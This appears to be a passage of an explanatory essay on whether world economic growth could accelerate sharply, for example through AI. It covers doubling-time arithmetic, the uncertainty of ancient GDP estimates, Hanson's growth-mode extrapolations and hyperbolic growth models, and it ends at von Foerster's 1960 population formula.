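# Whether economic growth will accelerate sharply again, and how to judge claims that it is about to

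## Growth rates, doubling times and the long-run record

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. World output took roughly a thousand years to double after the year 1, and it now doubles in about twenty. Most of the acceleration came with the spread of farming and, much later, of industry. Some economists and technologists expect another change on that scale, today most often because of artificial intelligence (AI). Others expect growth to slow gradually for the rest of this century. Judging between these views requires a little arithmetic and a lot of caution about estimates for centuries when nobody measured output.

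### Output, and output per person

Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value added in a year by all producers of goods and services in a country or region. Value added is what a producer sells less what it buys from other producers, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and gross world product (GWP) is real GDP for the whole planet. Since a haircut costs far less in a poor country than in a rich one, long-run world series also adjust for differences in living costs and express everything in "international dollars".

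Output per person is total output divided by population, so the growth rate of total output is roughly the growth rate of population plus that of output per person. For most of history, population growth accounted for nearly all of the growth in total output.

Poorer countries can raise output per person by adopting technology already in use elsewhere, which is called catch-up growth. The richest countries have nobody to copy and must rely on new technology, which is called frontier growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that only frontier growth can raise world income per person permanently, because catch-up growth stops once a country has caught up. He puts average growth in US output per person at 1.7% a year since 1820. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive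 Economic Growth* gives about 2% a year for the frontier since 1900.

Catch-up growth can be several times faster. Japan from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China for about three decades after 1978, grew at around 9 or 10% a year, and no large country has kept up a faster pace for so long. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on AI and growth, one side offers the many episodes of double-digit catch-up growth as a precedent for very fast growth in general. Japan and China do show that a society can build factories, move workers out of farming and retrain them fast enough to double output every seven or eight years. But they were mostly installing things that already existed, so their growth does not show that anyone can invent at that pace. Japan's growth also slowed long ago, and China's had fallen to 5% in 2025, with 4.5% forecast for 2026, according to ABC News'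 *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

### Doubling times

An economy that grows at a rate g each year is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Set that equal to 2, take logarithms, and the doubling time comes out as

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

with g written as a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03. For low rates there is a shortcut: divide 70 by the percentage.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
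|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 |

The right-hand column is included because people judge levels much better than rates. Hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between growth of 5% and 17%, but most people can form some opinion on whether their country will be twice or ten times as rich in fifteen years. Growing by a multiple of M over N years requires an annual growth rate of M^(1/N) − 1, so becoming twice as rich in fifteen years requires 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%.

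At the long-run American growth rate of 1.7% a year, income per person doubles in 41 years and rises tenfold in about 137. At 16.6% a year, it would rise tenfold in about 15 years, so a forecast of such growth implies that Americans will reach by the early 2040s a standard of living that the old pace would deliver in the 2160s. The forecast may be right, but it covers houses, medicine, travel and food as well as software, which is not obvious from the percentage alone.

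### Claims that sound alike

A prediction that growth is about to accelerate sharply may be any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The mildest form of acceleration is a one-off rise in the level of output. For example, a new technology might make the economy 10% richer over ten years, after which growth returns to its old rate. Growth during those ten years is about one percentage point higher than before, so nobody looking only at the growth figures for that period could tell this apart from a lasting change. Over a century, the two lead to very different levels of output. Growth of 3% a year for a hundred years multiplies output by 19, and a one-off gain of 10% raises that to 21. Growth of 4% a year multiplies output by 50.

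A lasting extra point or two of growth is a bigger claim, but still within ordinary experience. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports a smaller estimate from the OECD, the research organisation of the richer countries, that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if firms use it more widely and intensively. If the upper figure raised world growth from 3.3% to 3.9%, output would double in about 18 years instead of about 21. Economists would regard that as a great success, but it would not be a new economic era.

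Explosive growth is usually defined as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. This threshold is arbitrary, about ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, the economy doubles about every two years and eight months and is about fourteen times as large after a decade.

The most extreme claim is that the economy will enter a new growth mode, a long period of roughly constant growth at a far higher rate, in which output doubles in days or weeks. Hanson (1998) arrived at this possibility in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* by extending the pattern of earlier eras, and said the evidence for it was weak. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. Someone can find 30% annual growth plausible without accepting that growth this fast is plausible too.

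Public forecasts fall throughout this range, including in the gaps. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects three from people in or near the AI industry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, wrote of 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s, which OODA Loop interprets as 100% a year. Over ten years, the lowest of these rates would multiply output by less than 3 and the highest by 1,024, though all three get called predictions of explosive growth. Amodei's range is below the 30% line, and its lower end is close to the pace that Japan and China once sustained while catching up with richer countries.

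A claim that growth will accelerate sharply soon is different from a claim that it will do so one day, and the arguments for it tend to be weaker. A forecaster might give even odds to a transition (a lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy by a large factor) at some point in the next hundred years, but have no idea when. If the chance is the same in every year until it happens, the probability for the next ten years is about 7%. This forecaster can accept every theoretical argument that a transition is coming and still think a claim about the next decade is probably wrong. Raising the probability well above 7% requires evidence about when a transition will happen, not just that it is possible.

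### World output since the year 1

The longest series in common use comes from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which offers several versions. The one below does not adjust for the invention of new kinds of goods, and the dates come from interpolating between the years De Long lists.

| World output doubled between | Years taken | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
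| 1 and about 1040 | 1,040 | 0.07% |
| 1040 and 1585 | 545 | 0.13% |
| 1585 and 1773 | 190 | 0.4% |
| 1773 and 1863 | 90 | 0.8% |
| 1863 and 1904 | 41 | 1.7% |
| 1904 and 1941 | 37 | 1.9% |
| 1941 and 1961 | 19 | 3.7% |
| 1961 and 1976 | 15 | 4.6% |
| 1976 and 1997 | 21 | 3.3% |

De Long's estimates for earlier dates imply that output doubled about once every thousand years between 5000 BCE and the year 1, and about once every 200,000 years, on average, over the million years before farming. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses the same data, finds growth rates that range over five orders of magnitude. A constant rate fits that record very badly. People who fit models to it disagree about whether a handful of separate eras or one continuous acceleration describes it better.

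The table also shows that growth slowed after the 1960s. World output grew by a little over 5% a year in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.2% in the 1980s. For the years after De Long's series ends, Roodman notes that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Growth has therefore stayed between 3 and 4% in most periods since the 1960s, rather than declining steadily. This is still a break with the earlier pattern, in which growth had accelerated, with interruptions, for many centuries. AI Impacts describes the acceleration as having slowed over the twentieth century and reversed in its last decades, and Roodman finds that the observations since 1960 fall lower and lower within the range expected from the earlier record.

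Slower population growth accounts for only part of the step down. In De Long's figures population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s and 1.7% in the 1990s, while growth in output per person fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. (His figure for 2000 must be a projection, since the paper dates from 1998.)

In the United States, economic growth has been steady only when measured per person. Income per person kept growing at its average of 1.7% a year for two centuries, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person had grown at a constant 1.7%, total growth would have fallen from about 4.6% to 2.4% a year.

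### Where the ancient figures come from

Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* notes that systematic attempts to estimate national income began in the seventeenth century at the earliest. Every figure for an earlier date, including any for Roman GDP, is a modern estimate, nearly always made by multiplying a guess at the population by a guess at output per person.

The main authority on historical population is an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They based their estimates on evidence such as surviving censuses and the population density that a given type of farming could support. Angus Maddison, the economist whose work underlies nearly all long-run GDP series, used their numbers to fill gaps in his data and relied heavily on them for the period before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*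 (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Michael Kremer, whose population series De Long uses, also relied on them, as does Roodman.

Published estimates of past population seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Roodman explains that later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. De Long writes that the closeness of the estimates does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same". One author who did not follow the earlier figures put the population of 5000 BCE about eight times higher than everyone else.

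Incomes are even harder to estimate. Estimates usually start from Thomas Malthus's theory that any gain in output leads to more births and fewer deaths until population growth brings income per person back near subsistence. If that held until about 1800, it would be roughly right to assume a near-subsistence income for every ancient society. Roodman assumes $400 a year per person (in 1990 international dollars) for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For later dates he uses Maddison's world averages, $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, and fills in the years between by assuming that income and population rose together.

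De Long used population growth to estimate income per person in earlier periods. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher. The fit was close, and each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long interpreted this as the Malthusian mechanism at work and applied the same relationship to earlier dates, so that the population growth rate in 800, for example, gives an estimate of income per person in that year.

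Roodman gives several reasons for discarding the method. De Long takes a relationship from an era in which the world was escaping the Malthusian balance and applies it to one in which that balance still held. Some of the data points behind the relationship are themselves imputed. The method's results also fit poorly with the estimates for earlier centuries that Maddison later published. Maddison has income falling slightly between 1 and 1000 and then rising by a quarter between 1000 and 1500, while De Long's method produces a large rise in the first thousand years and almost none in the next five hundred.

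De Long's table also shows world output falling by 19% between 1100 and 1300, while population grows from 320 to 360 million. The fall looks like an artefact. Population in his source stops growing after 1200, and the formula turns zero population growth into a very low income, which reduces output. Roodman's series has a similar problem. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land, but Roodman ties income to population, so his world average income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

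De Long's preferred version also adjusts for new goods. He estimates that about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplies the growth of output per person since then by an extra factor of four, a step he calls somewhat arbitrary. This shortens the doubling that began in about 1773 from 90 years to 63. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also improved and multiplied between 800 and 1800, and he cannot quantify those earlier gains. Starting the adjustment in 1800 also adds growth to the data exactly where one is looking for a burst.

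To gauge how wrong these estimates could be, Roodman borrows error bands from HYDE, a database of past population that climate modellers use. The bands widen from ±1% for 2000 to ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. HYDE's compilers do not attach a probability to the bands, so they are better read as an admission of uncertainty than as confidence intervals.

Errors that large in the level of output change the estimated yearly growth rate very little when spread over a thousand years. Suppose De Long's figure for 1000 is right, but true output in the year 1 was 75% above or 75% below his figure. Growth over the millennium would then be 0.01% or 0.2% a year, both a tiny fraction of the modern rate. De Long also reports an alternative series that assumes a flat subsistence income before 1500. Using it moves the end of the first doubling from about 1040 to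 about 1150 but doesn't change the general shape.

The ancient data are too uncertain to give a precise ratio between modern and ancient growth rates. Today's growth of a little over 3% is about fifty times the first-millennium rate using De Long's series, and nearly eighty times using Maddison's incomes multiplied by the same population figures. Arguments that growth may jump by some factor because it has done so before are therefore imprecise too. The difference between the rates is much more certain, since growth rose by about three percentage points on any version of the data. But a rise of that size is a much weaker precedent for growth of 30% than the ratios suggest.

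Even for recent centuries, growth estimates depend on how different sources are joined. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* combines World Bank figures from 1990 onward, growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, back to 1820, and Maddison's own growth rates before that. Revisions to any of these sources change the estimated growth record. Felice's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* reports newer work that puts European income in 1500 above $1,000, compared with Maddison's $771. If that is right, Europe must have grown faster in the late Middle Ages and more slowly between 1500 and 1800 than Maddison thought, making its climb to the industrial era more gradual.

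### When growth began in England

England industrialised first and has much better records than the world as a whole, so it is the place to look for the beginning of sustained growth. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate England's total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined and the standard measure of technology in a broad sense. They avoid GDP estimates almost entirely and use wages and population, which are among the best-measured series over so long a period.

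In its simplest form their model is one equation:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how much land matters to production. More workers on the same land means a lower wage. While productivity is constant, wages and population move along a single curve, which shifts up when productivity rises. The Black Death, which struck England in 1348, makes it possible to estimate the curve's slope. It and the plagues that followed cut the population by about half for reasons unrelated to wages, and wages rose substantially. Once the slope is known, any combination of wages and population above the curve indicates higher productivity.

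For more than three centuries the points stayed on the curve. England's wages and population were almost exactly the same in 1630 as in 1300. During the seventeenth century both began to rise together, which moved the points off the old curve. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero from 1250 until about 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity takes 350 years to double at 2% per decade and about 140 years at 5%.

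The date of 1600 holds up when the economists use other wage series and population figures, and when they allow for the longer hours that people seem to have worked after the Middle Ages. Allowing for those hours raises the two growth rates to 3% and 6%. The model assumes that workers earned what their labour added to output, which the economists call a strong assumption for pre-industrial England. Their result also conflicts with earlier work. Gregory Clark's series shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas they find it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the gap to an error in the best-known version of his data. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that income per person rose slowly from 1270 onwards.

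The rate for the industrial period is more fragile because it depends on how much land mattered to production. If land had mattered as much in 1860 as it did in 1760, productivity would have had to grow by 16% per decade after 1800 to explain how wages rose while the population grew rapidly. But steam engines burned coal, so energy no longer had to come from fields and forests. When Bouscasse and colleagues let the importance of land (α) fall, as the modest rise in land rents suggests it did, α drops from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860 and estimated productivity growth drops from 16% to 5% per decade. Much of what looks like a sudden burst of invention was the end of a limit that scarce land had placed on production. Whether productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution appears as a moderate acceleration or a leap depends on whether one counts that change as a technological advance too.

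The change to modern growth had no single starting date, even in England, where it began. Productivity there started to rise almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which many historians link to the growth of English commerce, and two centuries before the factories. It rose by 2% per decade, or about 13% over sixty years, and no one at the time could have distinguished that from the effects of good and bad harvests.

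The other consequence is that ancient incomes may not always have been near subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues find that Malthusian pressure on wages in England was very weak, with the effect of a population shock taking more than a century to fade by half. At that rate, a few centuries of modest productivity growth could raise wages to several times their usual level, and wages would take centuries more to fall back. They suggest that this may have happened in ancient Greece, ancient Rome and Song China. A world series that assigns near-subsistence incomes to all ancient societies leaves such episodes out, so the flat early part of the curve probably hides accelerations that started and later ended.

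### The latest figures

The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In its October outlook, the IMF forecast 3.1% growth for 2026, with 2.1% for advanced economies and 3.7% for emerging and developing ones, ABC News reported. India, at 7%, was the fastest-growing large country. Most of the difference in growth rates between the richer and poorer groups comes from catch-up growth and population growth.

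On December 4, 2026, the OECD raised its forecast for global growth that year to 3.2%, from 2.9% in September, and projected 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028. Euronews' *Global economy to grow 3.2% in 2026 despite energy shock, OECD says* (2026) credits AI investment with part of the economy's resilience amid high interest rates and energy prices. That investment counts towards output as soon as firms buy the chips and put up the buildings, whether or not it later raises productivity. At a steady 3.2% a year, world output would double by 2048.

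## Growth as a series of distinct eras

People have long divided economic history into ages of hunting, farming and industry. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built a statistical model of these ages in 1998 and revised it several times over the next two years. In his account, world output has grown at only a few steady rates in two million years, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and the size of the next jump can be roughly estimated from the size of past ones. This leads to one of the most extreme forecasts in the debate, an economy that doubles about every two weeks, possibly before the end of this century.

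### How the model works

In the simplest version, world output Y is a sum of separate parts, and each part grows at its own constant rate forever:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Here D is the doubling time of a part and c is its size at year zero. A slow-growing part that starts large makes up nearly the whole economy for a long time, while a fast-growing part is still too small to notice. Once the fast-growing part catches up, total growth rises to the faster rate and stays there until an even faster-growing part catches up.

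Hanson fitted this model to De Long's preferred series, using other population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE, which gave him 54 data points. He needed four parts to fit them. The hunting part doubles every 230,000 years, the farming part every 860 years and the industry part every 15 years. The fourth part doubles every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson labels it with two question marks and suspects it is there only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry too quickly to match the gradual rise of industry.

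He therefore tried joining the modes with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists normally use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

Y = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a)

X is the old mode and Z the new one. If the exponent a equals 1, this is the plain sum again. If a is very large, Y is simply whichever of the two is bigger, and the economy switches abruptly. If a is close to zero, the change takes a very long time. Differentiating the formula shows that the economy's growth rate g is a weighted average of the rates of the two modes:

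g = (1 − s)·g_old + s·g_new, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(g_new − g_old)·(t − T)))

T is the date when the two modes are equal in size, and each mode's growth rate is ln 2 divided by its doubling time. The smaller a is, the longer the weight s takes to go from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

Three modes are enough with this formula. The table adds a row for the growth of animal brains, which Hanson treats as the mode before hunting.

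| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of output | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 | 9.2 so far | 0.094 |

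The brain figure comes from fossils. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together, these give a doubling time of 34 million years for brain size itself. Hanson includes the figure because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until brains reached human size. He concedes that brain growth is not obviously growth in world product.

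The exponents have a plausible interpretation. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting fairly sharply. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied the farms. With an exponent of 0.094, industry's weight in the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths, from roughly 1806 to 2234. The same rise would take 40 years in a plain sum of the two modes.

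The dates are harder to accept, because if industry became the larger part only in 2020, much of the non-farm economy of the twentieth century must count as part of the farming mode. A doubling time of 6.3 years also means growth of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never come near. Hanson took the current doubling time to be roughly 15 years, and he explains the gap by saying that the world is in the middle of a long, slow transition.

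### From past jumps to the next one

Hanson's extrapolation starts from the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. If the next mode is faster by the same factor as one of the past three, its doubling time will be 329 weeks divided by 152, 246 or 144. Hanson gets 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, and calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

To estimate when the next transition will come, he assumes that a mode ends after output has gone through as many doublings as some earlier mode had. He counts doublings instead of years because, in the explanation he finds simplest, a new way of growing becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. By this rule, the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 if it matched farming, or in 1996 if it matched hunting, but both dates had passed when he wrote. If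 it matches the sixteen doublings of brain size, it would end in 2072.

Hanson also tried counting a mode's doublings only from when it becomes the larger part of the economy. By this count, farming doubled 7.6 times between 4856 BCE and 2020. The same number of industrial doublings takes 48 years, which leads to 2067. Using the number of doublings for hunting instead gives 2075, and using the number for brains gives 2120. Unlike 1976 and 1996, these dates have not already passed, but they depend on the odd starting date of 2020, and nothing in the data favours one way of counting over the other.

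The four-part sum gives a much vaguer forecast. Its sample dates are 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, and the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The shortest of these doubling times is less than three weeks, and a fast-growing poor country has come within a factor of two of the longest.

Hanson gives an example of how suddenly a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks could arrive. The new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, so 4% growth would become 4.24%. The year before, the effect is under 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BCE to 2040.

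Hanson's numbers and confidence varied from draft to draft. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to a mailing list, put the change within the next 50 years or so and the new doubling time between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) based its estimate on the supply of investment capital instead and put the date about a century and a half away. By the spring of 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), Hanson told the mailing list that he now "basically" predicted a singularity, the technologists' word for runaway change, in the next century.

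The May 2000 draft said the world economy "will likely see" the new mode within a century. The later version is worded more cautiously, which suits the evidence better. As quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, it says "could see" instead and puts the doubling time at "roughly two weeks or less". The later version's abstract says the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode.

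### How the forecasts have done

Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900 and using it to predict output growth by 2000. The four-part sum predicted a 35-fold rise, about 5% below the actual 37-fold rise in his series. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted a 22-fold rise. It estimated the industrial mode's doubling time at 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data, but it placed the changeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the model predicts growth rates better than it predicts when changeovers happen.

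The 35-fold prediction is less impressive than it looks. De Long's allowance for new goods, the extra factor of four since 1800, amounts to about a doubling in each century. Without it, output rose about 19-fold in the twentieth century. The allowance adds about 0.7% to annual growth both before and after 1900, so part of what the model got right was a constant that De Long had added. Hanson also chose four parts after seeing the whole record, whereas a forecaster in 1900 would have had to guess that number.

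Growth from 2000 to 2025 is a fairer test of Hanson's model because he did not have that data. His published parameters are enough to calculate what each version of the model implies for those years.

| World output in 2025 as a multiple of 2000 | |
|---|---|
| CES version | 3.8 |
| Four-part sum | 3.1 |
| Actual, standard measure | at most 2.5 |
| Actual, with De Long's allowance for new goods continued | at most 2.9 |

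The actual figure is based on Roodman's series, in which output doubles between 2000 and 2019. Six more years of growth at 2025's rate of 3.5% would bring output to 2.5 times its 2000 level, but the pandemic recession kept the true figure a little lower. The last row is the proper comparison because Hanson's parameters come from data that include the allowance.

The four-part sum is slightly too high. The CES version is off by nearly a third and also gets the direction of change wrong. It predicts that growth rises from 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.8% in 2025 as the industrial mode takes over, but growth averaged 3.7% up to 2019 and was lower in 2025. Twenty-five years is a short test for a model whose errors, by Hanson's account, come mostly from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Still, the forecast of doubling every two weeks depends on an industrial mode in which the economy doubles every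 6.3 years, and growth has shown no sign of moving towards that rate.

Hanson seems to have stopped relying on that figure. In a later essay, which a blog reposted as *next really big enormous thing* (2006), he writes that output doubles about every fifteen years, "about sixty times faster than under farming", and that the next mode should arrive within about seven more doublings. (He equates these with seventy years, though seven doublings at fifteen years each take 105.) A starting point of fifteen years and a most recent jump of sixtyfold give a next doubling time between three weeks and three months. That would still transform the world beyond recognition, but the three estimates no longer agree as closely.

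### Are the modes real?

Both of Hanson's versions follow the historical series closely. He puts the average error at 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity in 2004. But each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has at most three. He chose the number of parts largely by whether the fitted curve looked right on a graph. The total squared error of the CES version is only 8.5% smaller than that of the four-part sum, so the data give little basis for choosing between an industrial mode that doubles every 6.3 years and one that doubles every 15. That choice moves the upper end of the forecast from about two weeks to four years.

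Hanson's growth rate for the hunting mode depends on little more than two population estimates. He starts with about ten thousand people two million years ago, and the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE is four million. Growing from one to the other takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is almost exactly the model's fitted doubling time. The fit therefore cannot show that growth in between was steady.

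Roodman objects to the estimates themselves. The figure for two million years ago comes from genetic work by John Hawks and colleagues. It describes the breeding population from which living people descend, which may have been far smaller than the number of people alive at the time. For a date in between, Hanson relies on Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million. Roodman found that Weiss's own inputs, 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed that the paper contained an error.

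These faults affect some of Hanson's conclusions more than others. In the older estimates that Roodman prefers, which start from 125,000 people in one million BCE, the population doubles about every 200,000 years, so the jump in growth rate from hunting to farming hardly changes. But the population doubles only five times during the hunting era, compared with 8.9 times in Hanson's figures. His observation that each mode multiplied output by a few hundred depends on the starting date he chooses, and so does every date he derives from that observation.

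A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, wondered whether the output estimates were independent of the exponential curves that the model fits to them. The worry is reasonable for the ancient part of the record, because scholars filled many gaps there by assuming smooth growth between a few known points.

Roodman points out that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already under way in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, only too small to see. In the four-part version, the industrial part of the economy in the year 1 comes to less than a trillionth of a cent. Hanson's own explanation, that a mode becomes possible only above some threshold, is far more believable, but the equation he fitted contains no threshold.

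Better evidence for a real break comes from a model in which growth accelerates continuously, without breaks. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) used such a model to simulate thousands of possible histories. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was each time higher than in at least 90% of the paths he had projected from earlier data. He takes this as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. That would make the industrial period a new era, but it would not show that eras arrive on a schedule.

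### Would the next jump resemble the last?

The three past speed-ups were of similar size (factors of 152, 246 and 144), but three is a tiny sample, and one of them concerns the growth of animal brains. If speed-ups vary randomly around a typical value (with a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale) and Hanson's doubling times are exactly right, a standard 90% prediction interval based on all three puts the next doubling time between five days and five weeks. Without the brain data, which come from fossils, the two jumps in human output give a much wider interval, from 16 hours to more than seven months.

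Even the wide interval assumes that there will be another jump and that it will come from the same distribution as the others. Cold Takes, a blog that argues for taking explosive growth seriously this century, sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, though it accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. That is a fair assessment, because the past jumps had such different causes. Farming raised growth by letting more people live on the same land, and industry by adding machines and organised research. It would be a coincidence if both changes multiplied the growth rate by the same factor and a third had to do so too.

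Hanson has since restated the idea on Overcoming Bias, writing that transitions between modes are similar in "their degree of suddenness and growth rate change factors." His own fit does not support the claim about suddenness, since the fitted exponent is 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. The two transitions are similarly sudden in a looser sense, because each took less than one doubling time of the mode before it.

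Hanson's work on the causes of growth predicts slower growth than his extrapolation does. A commenter on the same post quotes another of his papers, which models what happens when machines can do people's work. In that model, growth rises to 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months. This is explosive growth by the usual definition, but the doubling time is more than thirty times longer than the two weeks from his extrapolation. A forecaster who finds the mechanism convincing therefore doesn't have to accept the two-week figure.

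One commenter objected that Hanson's forecast was too fantastic. Hanson replied that similar predictions before earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. This is a good reason not to dismiss the forecast for its strangeness alone, but it does not make the forecast more likely, because it applies equally to strange predictions that never came true. The commenter also complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since nobody who heard it would be around to check.

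### Physical limits

An economy that doubles every two weeks has to build the equivalent of all its existing power stations, mines, factories and houses in that time, or produce twice as much with what it has. Hanson admits it is hard to see how this could happen. The nearest example he offers is computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. That is 26 to 52 times too slow, and hardware is only one industry, which could draw on the rest of the economy for materials and power.

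Hanson does expect limits, but later. He writes that even a "slow" new mode, doubling every two years, would last just forty years if it ran for twenty doublings, and he thinks growth would reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most. If a mode doubled every two weeks and had as many doublings as the hunting era, it would end in about four months. Roodman notes that Hanson could have extended this reasoning to a cascade of revolutions that ends in infinite output. If each mode is 150 times faster than the last, the mode after the two-week one would double about every two hours, and the one after that in under a minute.

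The series of jumps has to stop somewhere because, as Roodman argues, the flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior effectively caps what an economy on this planet can produce. Hanson's forecast requires at least one more jump. The earlier jumps all happened far below any such cap, so they give no information about whether another will occur.

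## Growth as one continuous acceleration

The long-run record may also show a single curve on which growth speeds up continuously, because the economy grows faster as it gets larger. Farming and industry would then be bumps on a long trend. Such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the best known of which was 13 November 2026.

### How growth reaches infinity

In exponential growth, the growth rate is constant. In hyperbolic growth, it rises with the size of the economy:

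growth rate = s · Y^B

Y is world output, s is a constant that sets the overall speed, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on output. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If B is 0.5, its growth rate is about 1.4 times as high.

Any B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date. To see why, take the quantity X = 1/Y^B, which shrinks as output grows. Differentiating it gives

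dX/dt = −s·B

There is no Y on the right-hand side, so X falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls at a constant speed reaches zero in a finite time, and when X is zero, Y is infinite. Dividing X by the speed of its fall gives the time left:

years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Adding up doubling times gives the same result. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long, or 0.68 times as long when B = 0.55. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, and the ones after that about 9, 6 and 4. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 41 years in total, ending by about 2060. By 2059 output would be a thousand times its 2019 level, and the next thousandfold rise would take less than eleven months.

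| B | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Year of infinity, after a 19-year doubling that ended in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 2284 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 2119 |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 2060 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2038 |

A small B delays infinity by centuries but does not prevent it.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* whose title gave November 13, 2026 as the date when human population would approach infinity. Gibbs (2026) recounts the forecast, which concerned population rather than economic output, in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

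Their reasoning began with what exponential growth leaves out. As Roodman explains, two groups that each grow at 2% a year also grow at 2% when counted together, so the members of an exponentially growing population might as well never meet. People do meet, and they copy each other's inventions. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people. They fitted the resulting equation to 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and B came out at almost exactly 1, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* Their formula was

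population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

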